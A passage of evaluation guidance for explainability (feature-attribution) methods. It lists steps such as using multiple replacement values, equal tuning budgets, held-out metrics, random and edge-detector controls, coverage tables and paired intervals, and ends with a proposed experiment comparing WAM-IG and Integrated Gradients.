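3. **Choose at least two replacement values.** They should differ in kind, such as a constant and a realistic fill, and each should have its own column of results. An average over both would hide a ranking that reverses. Run the model on an input made only of the replacement to see whether it already favours a class.

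4. **Set equal tuning budgets.** Give each method the same number of attempts on separate inputs, and enough samples to estimate all its scores. Enter one version of each method in the final comparison. This prevents a new method from winning through extra chances.

5. **Reserve a held-out metric.** Keep at least one metric out of all training, filtering and tuning, and make sure that it doesn't copy the way any method works. Add a planted feature if possible. Without these, a good score may show only that a method has learned the test.

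6. **Run controls.** Include a random ranking in each unit, with both scattered and compact regions, and an edge detector that ignores the model. They reveal tests that reward the shape of a map, and scores that look good or bad only because of the replacement value.

7. **Publish a coverage table.** For every combination of method, data type and network, mark whether the method ran unchanged, ran with an adaptation, failed or was left out, and give the reason. Readers then won't mistake a missing result for a bad one, or compare averages over different settings.

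8. **Report paired differences with intervals.** Show them for each network and dataset before any overall average, and correct for the number of comparisons. This prevents one extreme setting or one lucky pair from deciding the winner.

The most informative experiment for WAM would be fairly small. A tester could run Integrated Gradients and WAM-IG on the same scans and networks, convert both explanations to blocks of voxels, and remove equal numbers of blocks with two different fills. A second run could rank wavelet coefficients instead, comparing WAM-IG with ordinary pixel gradients converted to wavelets, which is possible because the transform can be reversed. If WAM-IG did better in both runs and also found a planted texture, the choice of unit alone could not explain its advantage.
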